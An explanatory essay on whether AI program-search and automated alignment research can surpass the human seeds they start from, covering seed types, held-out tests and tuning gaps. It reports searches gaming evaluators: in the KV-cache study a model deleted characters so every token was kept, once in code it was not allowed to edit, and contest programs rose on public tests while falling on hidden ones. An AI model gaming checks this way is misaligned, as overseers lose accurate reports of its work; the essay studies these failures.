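# Can AI-automated safety research get beyond the human work it is seeded with?

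## What counts as a human seed, and how automated search uses it

In automated research, AI systems carry out steps that people used to do, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Usually a large language model, an AI system trained on a vast body of text and code, proposes candidate solutions, and an ordinary computer program scores them. Mathematicians use such systems to look for better geometric constructions, and engineers use them to speed up algorithms. AI companies also want to use them for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that as AI begins to build itself, automating this work "becomes increasingly important to let safety research keep pace".

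All of these systems start from human work. People choose the problem, write the scoring program and usually supply a first attempt, and the language model has learned from much of what people have published. Researchers disagree about whether the results go beyond that work or only refine it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for searching over programs, on 67 mathematical problems. They found it excellent at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had spent the time to assemble from standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) instead raises the prospect of an "alien science" of ideas that people would not have considered and might one day be unable to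 check. This disagreement matters more as people delegate more research to AI. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), outline a research programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to make the next one safe and the agents' share of the work keeps growing.

A *seed* is any human-made input that a search starts from. *Seed dependence* is how much the search's result changes when someone removes, weakens or replaces a seed and keeps everything else the same.

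### One program search, step by step

Suppose a warehouse packs parcels into boxes that hold 10 kg each, and a program must choose a box for each parcel before the next one arrives. A second program, the *evaluator*, scores each candidate for this job. It gives the candidate nine parcels weighing 6, 5, 3, 4, 2, 5, 7, 3 and 5 kg, one at a time, and the score is the percentage of the opened boxes' capacity that the parcels fill. The parcels weigh 40 kg in total, so they need at least four boxes, and a candidate that uses only four boxes scores 100.

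| Program | Revised from | Rule for placing a parcel | Boxes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (starting program) | Use the newest box; open another if the parcel does not fit | 6 | 67 |
| B | A | Use the fullest box that can take the parcel | 5 | 80 |
| C | B | As B, but never load a box above 8 kg | 6 | 67 |
| D | B | As B, but skip a box if the parcel would leave exactly 1 kg free | 4 | 100 |

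A person writes program A. The search scores it and puts it in an archive. In the first round, the search picks A as the parent and prompts the language model to improve it, given its code and score. The model returns B, the evaluator runs it, and B enters the archive with a score of 80. In the next round, the search picks B as the parent and gets C, which is worse. It then returns to B and gets D, which wastes no space. D works because it avoids leaving 1 kg gaps, which no parcel is light enough to fill.

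Real searches repeat this round tens to thousands of times, and they differ mostly in how they choose parents and which programs they keep. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) used a search of this kind to write controllers that divide a mobile network's radio capacity among competing services. The search prompts the model for 16 fresh programs, then runs 12 rounds of four revisions each, drawing every parent at random from the four best programs so far. A program that crashes still counts as one of the 64 attempts. Other designs protect weaker programs by sorting the archive into a grid by features such as code complexity and keeping the best program in each cell. This way, an unusual program can survive long enough to become the parent of a better one.

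The model in this loop receives code and scores, but no information about where space is wasted. A *research agent* is a language model with tools. It can write its own test scripts, read their output, form a hypothesis and choose its next experiment before it submits anything for scoring. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case on a larger version of the packing problem, with bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100. The starting program was Best Fit, the same rule as program B. The agent generated 400 practice sequences, ran Best Fit on them and examined the space left in each bin. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated *U(L)*, the average space that a bin with *L* units free will end up wasting. It built a rule that places an item of size *s* in the bin where this reduces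 expected waste the most, which is the bin with the largest *U(L)* − *U(L* − *s)*. On test sequences hidden from the agent, the number of bins in excess of a theoretical minimum fell from 6.553% to 5.392%. The idea is related to the one in program D, but the agent reached it by measuring.

Agents that do alignment research run a longer version of the same cycle. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments on their own. Each AAR reads a survey of earlier work and a leaderboard of its peers' results, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the most promising one. It then spends about half an hour training a small model with that method, submits the model for scoring and posts the result for the other AARs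 to read.

### Five kinds of seed

The most visible seed is the *starting artefact*, which in a program search is the starting program. It can be nearly empty. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a "minimal code skeleton" from which the system developed a procedure for discovering new matrix multiplication algorithms. The starting artefact can also be an expert's finished work, as in some of the radio experiments.

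A *research direction* suggests where to look and includes no code. Anthropic gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction. One agent was to use interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internals, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. Even a one-sentence hint can greatly improve the results. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, the search found sets of size *q*² − O(*q* log *q*), where *q* is the number of points on a line. They then reran the search and told the system that *q*² − *q*^(3/2) + O(*q* log *q*) was possible, but not how to build such a set. It "immediately" found sets that left out on the order of *q*^(3/2) of the plane's *q*² points, a number that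 grows much faster than *q* log *q*.

An automated search can draw on the *literature* by looking papers up or through what the model learned from papers in training. In the study by Chen and colleagues, four "librarian" agents wrote the survey that every AAR read. On sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposed methods then built on the approach of one earlier paper. Taking away web access stops a model from looking papers up, but does not remove what it learned in training. Georgiev and colleagues found that one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, for a related problem in four dimensions, matched a published one almost everywhere, although nobody had supplied the paper. The match alone does not show whether the system worked the construction out afresh or drew on something it had absorbed.

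*Problem formulation* covers what people decide before any search begins: what the search may edit, what information a program receives, and what counts as a solution. In the warehouse example, the rule that parcels arrive one at a time is part of the formulation. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) report a more consequential case in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. AlphaEvolve and every search method they tested had lowered the best known bound for a certain inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to cover a larger class of functions, and every method they ran on it reached 0.3482 for the same money. A formulation can also exclude ideas. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve could edit only one function, which received a fixed list of numbers describing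 each geometric singularity. A property missing from that list could not appear in any solution, however long the search ran.

People rarely formulate a problem correctly on the first attempt. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) observed 11 mathematicians running more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and found that they repeatedly revised their problem statements in response to the results. Some of that human work enters the search as a new seed partway through, so a report that describes only the final setup will omit it.

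The last human input is the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify and which carries human choices into the result. For example, the radio controllers' most striking behaviour is to drop a service whose signal has faded too far and give its capacity to others. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari point out that their scoring rule rewards this because it gives no partial credit for a missed target, and that a contract that paid for partial delivery would favour a different allocation. Evaluators also contain mistakes. Bäuerle and colleagues describe candidates that wrongly received a high score because they returned an unexpected type of data.

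A run can have some of these seeds without others. Chen and colleagues compared runs in which the AAR began from a researcher's idea with runs in which it chose its own direction, but the AAR read the same survey in both. The comparison therefore tests whether a human needs to set the direction once the AAR has the literature. As they say, it does not test whether human ideas help.

### Three ways of getting beyond a seed

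"Getting beyond" a seed can mean at least three things. A search may score higher than its seed, reach a solution with a different structure, or succeed without the seed.

In the radio study, searches using a fairly small model (Claude Haiku 4.5) improved on the human seed but did not come close to matching it when they started without it. An expert's hand-written controller scored 0.613 on simulated channel conditions that were not used in the search. Searches that started from this controller averaged 0.677. Searches with the same number of proposals but no starting program reached 0.327, about half the expert's score. That was still better than asking the model for 64 independent programs and keeping the best one, which scored 0.158.

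Two details of the setup qualify both halves of that result. The search keeps the seed in its archive and returns the best program there, so a seeded run can never finish below its starting point on the simulated conditions used for selection. This guarantees some of the success if success means scoring at least as high. The expert's rule also contains the formula that links signal quality to data rate, which the task prompt leaves out. Removing the seed therefore removed factual information as well as code, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

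A search can also find a human result it was not given, without improving on it. Google DeepMind reported that on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. If a rediscovered solution was in neither the prompt nor the model's training data, finding it is better evidence of independence from human work than a small improvement on a strong seed.

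Structure is the hardest of the three to judge, because a score does not reveal it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists possible causes of a rising score: a new algorithm, different constants in an old one, a recombination of ideas already in the model, or a quirk of the evaluator. One of its examples of a structural edit replaces a 14-sided arrangement of points with two concentric heptagons. An edit at the other extreme changes a single number. Many cases fall in between. Program D is program B with one exception added. The rule from *AgenticEvolve* ranks bins by an entirely new quantity but still uses a small Best Fit term to break ties.

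### Held-out tests, matched budgets and the luck of the winner

Program D had a perfect score, but the search had fitted it to nine particular parcels. Given four new parcels of 6, 3, 6 and 3 kg, it doesn't put a 3 kg parcel on top of a 6 kg one, so it opens three boxes and scores 60. Program A, the crude rule D descends from, needs two boxes for the same parcels and scores 90.

A *held-out test*, which the search never sees and nobody uses to choose the winner, is meant to catch this. The second condition is easy to break. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their AARs, but then used it to pick which of the leading methods to examine further. They note that this made it a validation set, and they relied on a separate behavioural audit as the test. The score that guides a search can differ greatly from a hidden one. On one programming-contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues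 found that a search raised its public score while its rating on the contest's private tests fell by 1,610 points.

Comparisons also need a *matched budget*, meaning that every method gets the same number of proposals or the same amount of computing. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem. Peng and colleagues report cost and the number of officially scored submissions separately, because their agents may run up to ten private experiments before each submission, and counting submissions alone would make the agents look more efficient than they are. None of the common measures includes the hours a person put into the seed, so a search from an expert's program and a search from scratch count as matched if both get 64 proposals, even though the first also draws on the expert's earlier work.

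The remaining problem is that short tests give noisy scores, and picking the highest of many noisy scores rewards luck as well as quality. If 16 candidates each have a true accuracy of 70%, chance moves their scores on a 16-question test by about 11 points in either direction (one standard deviation, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 16)). The best of 16 independent scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the winner will appear to get about 90% right although it is no better than the rest. With 256 questions, it would appear to get about 75% right.

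Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using loops where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The inflation also grows with the number of candidates. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), choosing a candidate and reporting its score on the same data inflated the score by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 with fifty. A method that reported on held-out items kept the bias within 0.4 points.

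The simple calculation overstates the problem because it treats the candidates' luck as independent. Candidates usually face the same questions, and luck that they all share cannot help one of them win. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, the bias grew with the search budget but reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the standard bound predicts. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of machine-learning competitions that found little sign of serious overfitting. In its stress tests, however, research agents had access to individual validation examples and were instructed to push the validation score hard, and they found tricks that worked only on those examples. This kind of luck does not arise in much of mathematics. For example, a valid packing of circles stays valid however many others the search has tried.

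When scores are noisy, a search can appear to beat its seed without improving on it, because it usually scores the starting program once but picks the highest scorer from many candidates. Hu and Tang suggest scoring both the starting and final versions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This removes the selection bias on average, but any single estimate can still be off by about 6 points, which is more than some of the gains such loops report.

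## Experiments that change the starting program

Program search has relied on human starting code from the beginning. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) describes FunSearch, an early system that Google DeepMind published in 2024, as evolving one Python function. People wrote everything around that function. A year later, AlphaEvolve let the model edit any block of code that the user marked as open to change. Georgiev and colleagues started their mathematical runs from a few simple programs, and the model's edits also drew on advice an expert had written for it.

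These systems used the starting program mostly to get the search running. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that search frameworks typically accept a single program, a generic pool, or whatever the user inserts by hand. Experiments that hold the search fixed and change the starting program are newer, and there are few of them.

### One search, five starting programs

The most direct test is the radio study by Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari. Their controller divides 100 points of radio capacity among four services with guaranteed data rates and a fifth that takes what is left. The four guaranteed services may together use at most 70 points. Even with perfect reception they would need 80, so the controller must always choose which service falls short of its guaranteed rate. Reception for each service fades and recovers on its own schedule, and the controller receives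 this information one step late.

During the search, the evaluator ran every candidate on the same 16 simulated channel traces and kept the worst score, which favors controllers that never fail badly. Afterwards, the researchers ran each winner on 200 new traces and averaged the scores. The two scales differ, so the expert's hand-written rule scores 0.541 on the first and 0.613 on the second. A reference policy given the true state of every channel scores about 1.05 on both.

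The comparison described earlier, between searching with and without the expert's rule, covers three of the seven configurations tested. Each configuration had ten runs of 64 proposals.

| Search begins from | Seed's score on the search traces | Winner's score on new traces (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No program, 64 independent prompts | – | 0.158 ± 0.160 |
| No program, evolution from scratch | – | 0.327 ± 0.192 |
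| Fixed-threshold program | −0.048 | 0.529 ± 0.219 |
| Greedy program | 0.204 | 0.608 ± 0.081 |
| "Prompting" program | 0.297 | 0.436 ± 0.104 |
| Expert rule | 0.541 | 0.677 ± 0.045 |
| Champion of an earlier search | 0.678 | 0.712 ± 0.007 |
| *Expert rule without any search* | 0.541 | 0.613 |

Not all of these seeds are human work. People wrote the expert rule, then tried nine settings of its two adjustable numbers on the search traces and kept the best, so it is already the product of a small search. An earlier evolutionary run produced the champion. The prompting program's name suggests that the model wrote it without any evolution. The fixed-threshold program is the study's baseline, and the label "greedy" doesn't show who or what wrote that seed. The table is therefore better evidence about starting programs in general than about human-written ones.

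Every seed helped, but only the two strongest led to controllers that beat the expert rule on average, although the greedy seed came within 0.005 of it. The search improved better seeds less. On the search traces, it added 0.076 to the expert rule and 0.003 to the champion.

In the middle rows, though, the greedy seed surprisingly led to much better controllers than the prompting seed (0.608 against 0.436), despite scoring lower itself (0.204 against 0.297). One possible explanation is that short programs are easier to improve, since the greedy program has 40 lines and the prompting program has 134. But the two also differ in structure and in what they encode about the radio link, and Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari say that their comparison cannot be used to separate these explanations.

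The researchers examined one controller from the runs with the prompting seed. To decide how much capacity a service needs, the controller estimates the data rate that each point of capacity will deliver. One coefficient in that estimate was 11.8, which gives 12 Mbps per point when reception is perfect, but the simulator never delivers more than 2.39 Mbps. The controller therefore gave services far too little capacity when reception was good. The researchers changed only that coefficient, from 11.8 to 2.19, which makes the estimate correct for perfect reception. The controller's score on the search traces rose from 0.323 to 0.726, higher than the champion's.

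So this program needed a number that anyone with the radio's efficiency curve could have supplied, not a better algorithm. The repair is one hand-picked case, and the researchers tested it only on the traces that had guided the search. But they inspected five controllers that had fallen short of the expert rule, and each had an error of this general kind in its rate estimate or allocation logic.

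This also suggests why a seed with a negative score could help. The fixed-threshold program is a poor controller because it doesn't coordinate services, and its score is below zero because it loses points for every missed guarantee. However, like the expert rule, it contains the efficiency curve that the prompt leaves out. A search that starts from this program can discard the bad decisions and keep the formula. A simpler explanation may be that any working program shows the model how to fit the interface. The prompting seed does that too and helped less, which is evidence against this explanation, but results from the fixed-threshold seed vary so much between runs that the order of the two seeds could easily change. Running the search from scratch with the curve written into the prompt would show which explanation is right.

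If the curve is what helped, then part of the apparent dependence on a starting program is dependence on how the researchers chose to formulate the problem in the prompt. The model was sensitive to that choice in a smaller version of the task with one guaranteed service. When the prompt stated the facts about the radio environment confidently, 13 of the first 20 programs included a rule for releasing capacity during a deep fade, compared with 3 of 20 when the prompt hedged the same facts. No wording led to a correctly placed threshold for the rule, but the search found one that worked.

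### When the seed is far from the answer

In the radio study, even the search from scratch made some progress. In a second project, the good solutions belonged to a different family of programs from the seed.

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or part of a word) and consults them each time it writes a new token. For long prompts, this store, called the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens' entries to throw away. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for such policies with a method called CacheCraft. Each candidate program scores every token and keeps the entries with the highest scores. A language model then answers questions from RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests finding things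 in long texts, using only the kept entries. The model they used for the search scores about 96 when all entries are kept.

The project went through five versions.

| Version | Entries discarded | What the candidate programs worked with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 12% | Five general signals, such as the overall attention a token receives and its position | 76.9 |
| V2 | 12% | The same signals, new seed | 83.0 |
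| V3 | 12% | The same signals, new seed | 83.6 |
| V4 | 12% | The same signals plus the user's question | 85.5 |
| V5 | 83% | Three new signals, and selection of tokens in blocks | 91.2 before the search, 91.4 after |

The last row is a much harder test than the others because the policy keeps only 17% of the entries. V4 trailed published methods by about 40 points there. After this failure, the researchers used the literature to review 17 candidate signals, took the idea of selecting tokens in blocks from a published method called ChunkKV, and wrote a new seed. It combined three signals, none of them among V1's five: the attention a token gets from the most recent part of the prompt, the attention its neighbours get, and the highest attention it gets from any one group of the model's attention heads.

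That seed scored about 91.2 before the search began. The search then ran for 25 iterations and changed the weights on the three signals from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which added about 0.2 points. The real gain may be smaller, since a separate ablation in the paper lists the finished policy at 91.23. Poudel and colleagues say that evolution acted as a "weight tuner" here. Pelleriti and colleagues studied how common this is in other searches by examining each edit in a collection of 121 runs.

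With 88% of the entries removed, the policy scores 84.6. The best published method in the comparison scores 69.2, and a policy built on the old V1 signals scores 17.4. Changing the signals therefore added about 67 points, but the search did not make that change.

Poudel and colleagues tried several times to test whether the search could have found the signals that V5 relies on if given more time. They first went back to the V1 seed, made all 17 signals available to the candidate programs, and ran 500 iterations at 83% compression. The search dropped two of the five original signals and reweighted the other three. It reached 73.4, well below ChunkKV's 85.1, and never used the signals that V5 relies on. They then ran four more searches of 500 iterations with larger populations, more separate subpopulations and, in most of them, more randomness in the model's proposals. None of those programs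 used V5's signals either.

Two of the four policies initially scored 95.6, almost the same as with no compression. The model had deleted a few characters from the line that selects the best tokens, so the program kept every token, and the evaluator did not check for this. After the researchers repaired that line, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0 at 88% compression.

The worst failure came from a seed that, like the published method ExpectedAttention, used the size of each token's key as its only signal. A candidate had to score 45 on a quick first test to reach the full one, and the best candidate in 500 iterations scored 6.2. The threshold may have made the result worse, because only programs that pass it enter the archive. A revision that doubled a very low score would have been discarded, so the search had no small improvements to build on.

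One long run did reach the right family of programs. The researchers rewrote its seed so that the model could edit only the scoring formula, and they listed the additional signals, including the three winning ones, as required inputs. At iteration 1,073 the best program used exactly those three signals, with different weights, and scored within about half a point of the finished policy. By iteration 1,264 a new program had displaced it by deleting the same few characters as before, this time from code the model was not supposed to edit. The researchers launched two other 1,500-iteration runs, but both stalled before saving any results.

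This result is encouraging for program search, but it is weak evidence that a search can reach a good solution from a distant seed, because the people who prepared the run already knew which three signals worked and put the signals' names where the model would see them. In the earlier runs, the same signals were available but did not appear in the code the model was editing, and the model did not use them.

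Poudel and colleagues dispute the charge that their result is due entirely to the seed. They argue that the V5 seed is itself a product of CacheCraft, because the method includes more than mutation and selection. When a search stalls or starts to cheat, the method treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the inputs, the seed or the evaluator, and calls for changing it. The plateau at V3 prompted the review of signals, and the collapse of V4 under heavy compression prompted the move to a harder test. On this view, an assessment should cover the whole loop, of which the last 25 iterations are a small part.

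I think this is a fair description of how the policy came about, but it raises the question of who did the reformulating.

Poudel and colleagues write of the step from V4 to V5, "We therefore changed both the operating point and the feature surface." In their pseudocode, the automated part of the loop chooses parents, requests edits, scores the results and moves programs between subpopulations, but it doesn't read papers or redefine the inputs. The researchers did that themselves, using the failed searches as evidence about where to look.

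Their other arguments are less relevant here than they might seem. The finished policy ranks first in all 12 high-compression tests across two models and two text lengths, with no retuning, but this shows only that the policy is good, not where it came from. An analysis of 621 programs from 13 runs is more relevant. Programs that put more weight on the three winning signals tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.51), and the share of weight on those signals grew during every run. Selection therefore does push programs towards the right family once the signals are available.

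A further experiment supports the same conclusion. The finished policy does poorly on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents. The researchers used that test as the evaluator and ran 500 iterations starting from that policy, but none produced a better program. They concluded that the available inputs lacked the signals this task needs, and that the remedy would be another seed informed by the literature.

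These results come from one problem and one fairly small proposer, a compressed version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Poudel and colleagues call their result "a reachability bound, not a no-go theorem" and expect a much stronger model might cross the gap. The choice of model matters in such searches. In the radio study, 65% of the programs from a small Gemini model failed to load or crashed, compared with 5% of those from Claude.

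### Stronger models and simpler seeds

With stronger models, a better seed is not always an advantage. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, to search for better algorithms for computer systems. One task was to reorder the rows and columns of a table so that a language model reading it could reuse more of its earlier work. The search stagnated when it started from a seed that did not reorder columns, and it never found that different rows can use different column orders. Starting from the best published algorithm, it produced a version that was about three times faster and did the job about as well.

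The opposite happened in a scheduling task, where the program had to finish a job before a deadline on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. A simple greedy seed led to better results than a stronger published policy, which the researchers thought had restricted the search to small refinements.

They advise starting from three to five different programs. On the table task, the combined score for speed and reuse never exceeded 0.74 when every subpopulation began with the best published algorithm. With a mixture of basic and more advanced programs, one subpopulation reached 0.776. A strong starting program can therefore raise the score the search begins with while lowering the best score it can reach.

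In another case from the same study, the seed contained almost nothing. The task was to order database transactions so that they conflict as little as possible, and the starting program ordered them at random. Under the usual restrictions, GPT-5 arrived at the best published algorithm within 100 iterations, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the model probably having seen the paper in training. They then relaxed the restrictions so that the program could examine the whole batch in advance and take longer to order it, and the search found a schedule 60% shorter than the published algorithm's. They know of no earlier results for that version of the problem, which makes simple recall less likely. The comparison is a little unequal, since the older algorithm works quickly and without seeing the whole batch in advance. The new algorithm also builds on the same greedy idea. Still, the improvement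 is very unlikely to have come from the starting program. People contributed the relaxed problem and, through the training data, the literature.

How much the seed matters also depends on the search method. In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) train one model to write scaffolds for a second, fixed model that does the searching. One task is to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The starting program scores 0.96. A standard evolutionary search with a 9-billion-parameter model reached 1.17. With the trained scaffolds, the same small model scored 2.636, which matches the leading systems, so the standard search's low score could have been wrongly attributed to the seed.

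They also varied the seed directly, on the second autocorrelation inequality. The aim is to find a function whose convolution with itself is as close as possible to a flat block, and a perfect block would score 1. The score rose from 0.896 to 0.922 in 15 rounds from the default program, and from 0.909 to 0.930 from a stronger program released with an earlier system. The gap between the two runs roughly halved, from 0.013 to 0.007. Each figure comes from a single run with the 9-billion-parameter model, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

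Replacing the small model with GPT-5.5 had a larger effect on this problem, but only with one of two scaffolds. GPT-5.5 reached 0.964, a new record, with a scaffold from a 27-billion-parameter model's run, but only 0.934, no better than the small model, with one from the 9-billion-parameter run. These are also single runs, but they suggest that a strong model's results can still depend heavily on the scaffold it starts from, even when that scaffold comes from another model's run.

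The circle-packing records of September 2026 seem at first to be the best example of a simple seed being enough. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a basic solver and asked it to propose complete replacements, one at a time. After 14 rounds, at a total cost of $27.72, the system had improved on ten records by 2.4% to 5.4%. The records were from Packomania, a public database of the best known packings, which accepted all ten results.

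But Sander's own results show that the starting solver beat all ten records at iteration 0, before the model had proposed anything. The search then raised the total over all 12 targets by 0.59, from 59.39 to 59.98. The ten new records exceed the old ones by 2.59 in total, so the starting solver accounts for at least three-quarters of the improvement.

The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles. Adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it, and the same is true of the records for 103, 105 and 106. On the two smaller targets, 26 and 32 circles, the system matched the existing records or came within a millionth of them, but beat neither.

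Still, in the first five rounds Fable 5.1 introduced hexagonal starting layouts and a method that repeatedly disturbs and repairs a good packing, and these account for nearly all of the 0.59 that the search added. Sander did not run the search without the solver, so the experiment cannot show how far the model would have got alone. Since it wrote these improvements, it could very probably have written the basic solver too.

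### Seeds written by machines

Several groups already use a model to write the starting programs. Kravatskiy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write five of them from a single prompt and correct them until they ran without errors. A cheaper model then evolved them. In one task, fitting 11 identical hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, the search reduced the side of the outer hexagon to 3.9245, compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. The same program later set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons.

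People decided what those starting programs should look like, though they did not write them. Kravatskiy and colleagues required each program to have one part that creates a first arrangement, one that improves an arrangement, and one that disturbs it. They wrote a fixed outer loop that alternates between disturbing and improving and keeps the best arrangement so far. This is a classical optimisation method called basin-hopping. The same search engine without this structure reached 3.9296, and when they applied its program to 12 hexagons, the hexagons overlapped. In this case the human idea that mattered was how to formulate the problem.

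People also modified the evolved programs afterwards. An expert replaced the optimiser in one and adjusted some of its settings, which led to records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the evolved program reached 0.951 by itself. It reached 0.963 after a person modified it to start from AlphaEvolve's published solution, which scores 0.961, so most of the improvement came with the new starting point.

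A better starting program seems to help current models too. *FrugalEvo* (2026) describes a search with two GPT-5.6 models, in which the cheaper one refines the initial program before the more expensive one looks for new strategies. It reports that skipping the refinement lowered both the average and the best result on both tasks tested. The refinement costs little and involves no human work, so it is a way to depend less on a person's first attempt. This result does not show what would happen with no initial program.

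Yang and colleagues collect programs from earlier runs into a pool that later searches can reuse. Their system, TurboEvolve, groups the programs by similarity, assigns one group to each subpopulation in the search, and exchanges a few of the best programs between groups. They compared this with assigning the same programs at random. With the full pool, the two methods performed about equally well, because the best program already left little room for improvement. When they removed the best 20% of the programs, the searches with sorted groups kept improving for longer and finished ahead of those with random assignment.

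This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that variety among seeds can matter as much as their scores. But every search in the comparison had a pool, so the comparison cannot show how much the pool helped. The later search's budget also excludes the earlier runs, just as it excludes a human expert's hours. Each of those earlier runs needed its own starting point.

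## What program search adds once the problem is set up

The experiments so far studied seed dependence by changing what a search starts from. Pelleriti and colleagues left the starting point alone and examined what the search did to it, using EvoTrace, the collection of 121 runs mentioned earlier. They ran four search frameworks with five language models on 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and the other ten are programming-contest problems where the goal is to write the best-scoring heuristic. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and EvoTrace includes every program, prompt and score. A companion tool, EvoReplay, restores any point in a run so that a researcher can repeat a step or change one thing about it.

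### What the edits changed

In the median run, only six edits separate the starting program from the winner on mathematical tasks, and four on contest problems. Most of a run's roughly 100 programs are therefore not ancestors of the winner. Some may still have helped, because the frameworks can show the model other programs besides the parent. A few edits can also add up to a large change, since a single edit can rewrite the whole program. The best mathematical programs were typically a third longer than the starting program and contained 70% more constants. The contest programs were already large at the start and ended at about the same size.

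About 30% of the lines that the models added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, deleted it again and put it back again. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The 30% figure may overstate the waste. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as exact copies, but they write in their appendix that the total also includes lines that match except for their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing.

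A language model then sorted each edit into one or more of nine types. Changing constants was the most common type, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an external library, 1.61 times for edits that made the code more efficient, and 1.55 times for edits that replaced a core algorithm.

The evidence is mixed on whether these searches should spend less effort on constants and more on new algorithms. The library figure rests on 104 edits, and library edits are the one type for which the model's labels failed the check against a human's. One of those edits raised the score by 0.991, but it replaced a placeholder comment where a program was meant to be pasted in, so almost any working code would have helped. Constant changes are also 1.32 times as common among the edits that set a new best score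 as among edits in general, and Pelleriti and colleagues do not list algorithm replacements among the types overrepresented there.

How often a search changes only the numbers in a line of code also depends on how people ask for edits. On one contest problem, when a DeepSeek model returned only its changes, 20% of the changed lines repeated a deleted line with different numbers. When the same model had to write out the whole program each time, the share was 2%.

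Not every gain was real. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 contest results on the contest organisers' hidden tests. By their count, nine had improved on both the hidden and public tests, nine had become worse on the hidden tests, and twelve had not changed.

### The tuning gap

If many edits only change constants, an ordinary optimiser might do that part of the work more cheaply. To test this, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure *s* with a list of adjustable constants θ. They hold the structure fixed, search for the best constants, and compare the result with the best score of the whole evolutionary run. The difference is the *tuning gap*:

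Δ(*s*) = (best score of the run) − max over θ of *f*(*s*(θ))

Here *f* is the evaluator's score. A large positive gap means the run found something that tuning this one program could not. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning would have done at least as well as the run.

A language model reads the program, picks up to eight constants and proposes a range for each. Bayesian optimisation then tests 24 settings with the same evaluator that the search used. This standard method uses the scores so far to decide which values to try next.

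The most striking case is a Heilbronn problem, in which the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. One evolutionary run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations. Pelleriti and colleagues took a program from the middle of that run, tuned its constants and got 0.886, so the tuning gap is 0.521 − 0.886 = −0.365. The run had already produced a program that could score much higher, but it never found the right constants.

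This was the largest gain, but tuning often helped, improving 22 of the 36 mid-run programs tested. Of the 15 tuned programs compared with the run's final best score, 13 matched or beat it, with a median advantage of 0.025.

The true gap could be even smaller, because 24 trials rarely find the best constants. In six of the 36 cases, the tuned program scored below the original, which could not happen if tuning had found the best constants (unless the evaluator is noisy). But the constants can include the number of restarts, which the optimiser may raise tenfold. Some tuned programs may therefore have scored higher because they did more computation in each evaluation, so 24 trials do not necessarily use much less computation than 100 iterations. However, the evolutionary search was also free to raise these constants.

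This doesn't mean that the original starting program contained the solution, because the tuned programs came from the middle of a run, after the search had had time to change the algorithm. In the warehouse example, program D skips a box if a parcel would leave exactly 1 kg free, and an optimiser could tune that 1 kg. But program A, the human seed, only ever uses the newest box, so it has no such constant and no amount of tuning would turn it into D.

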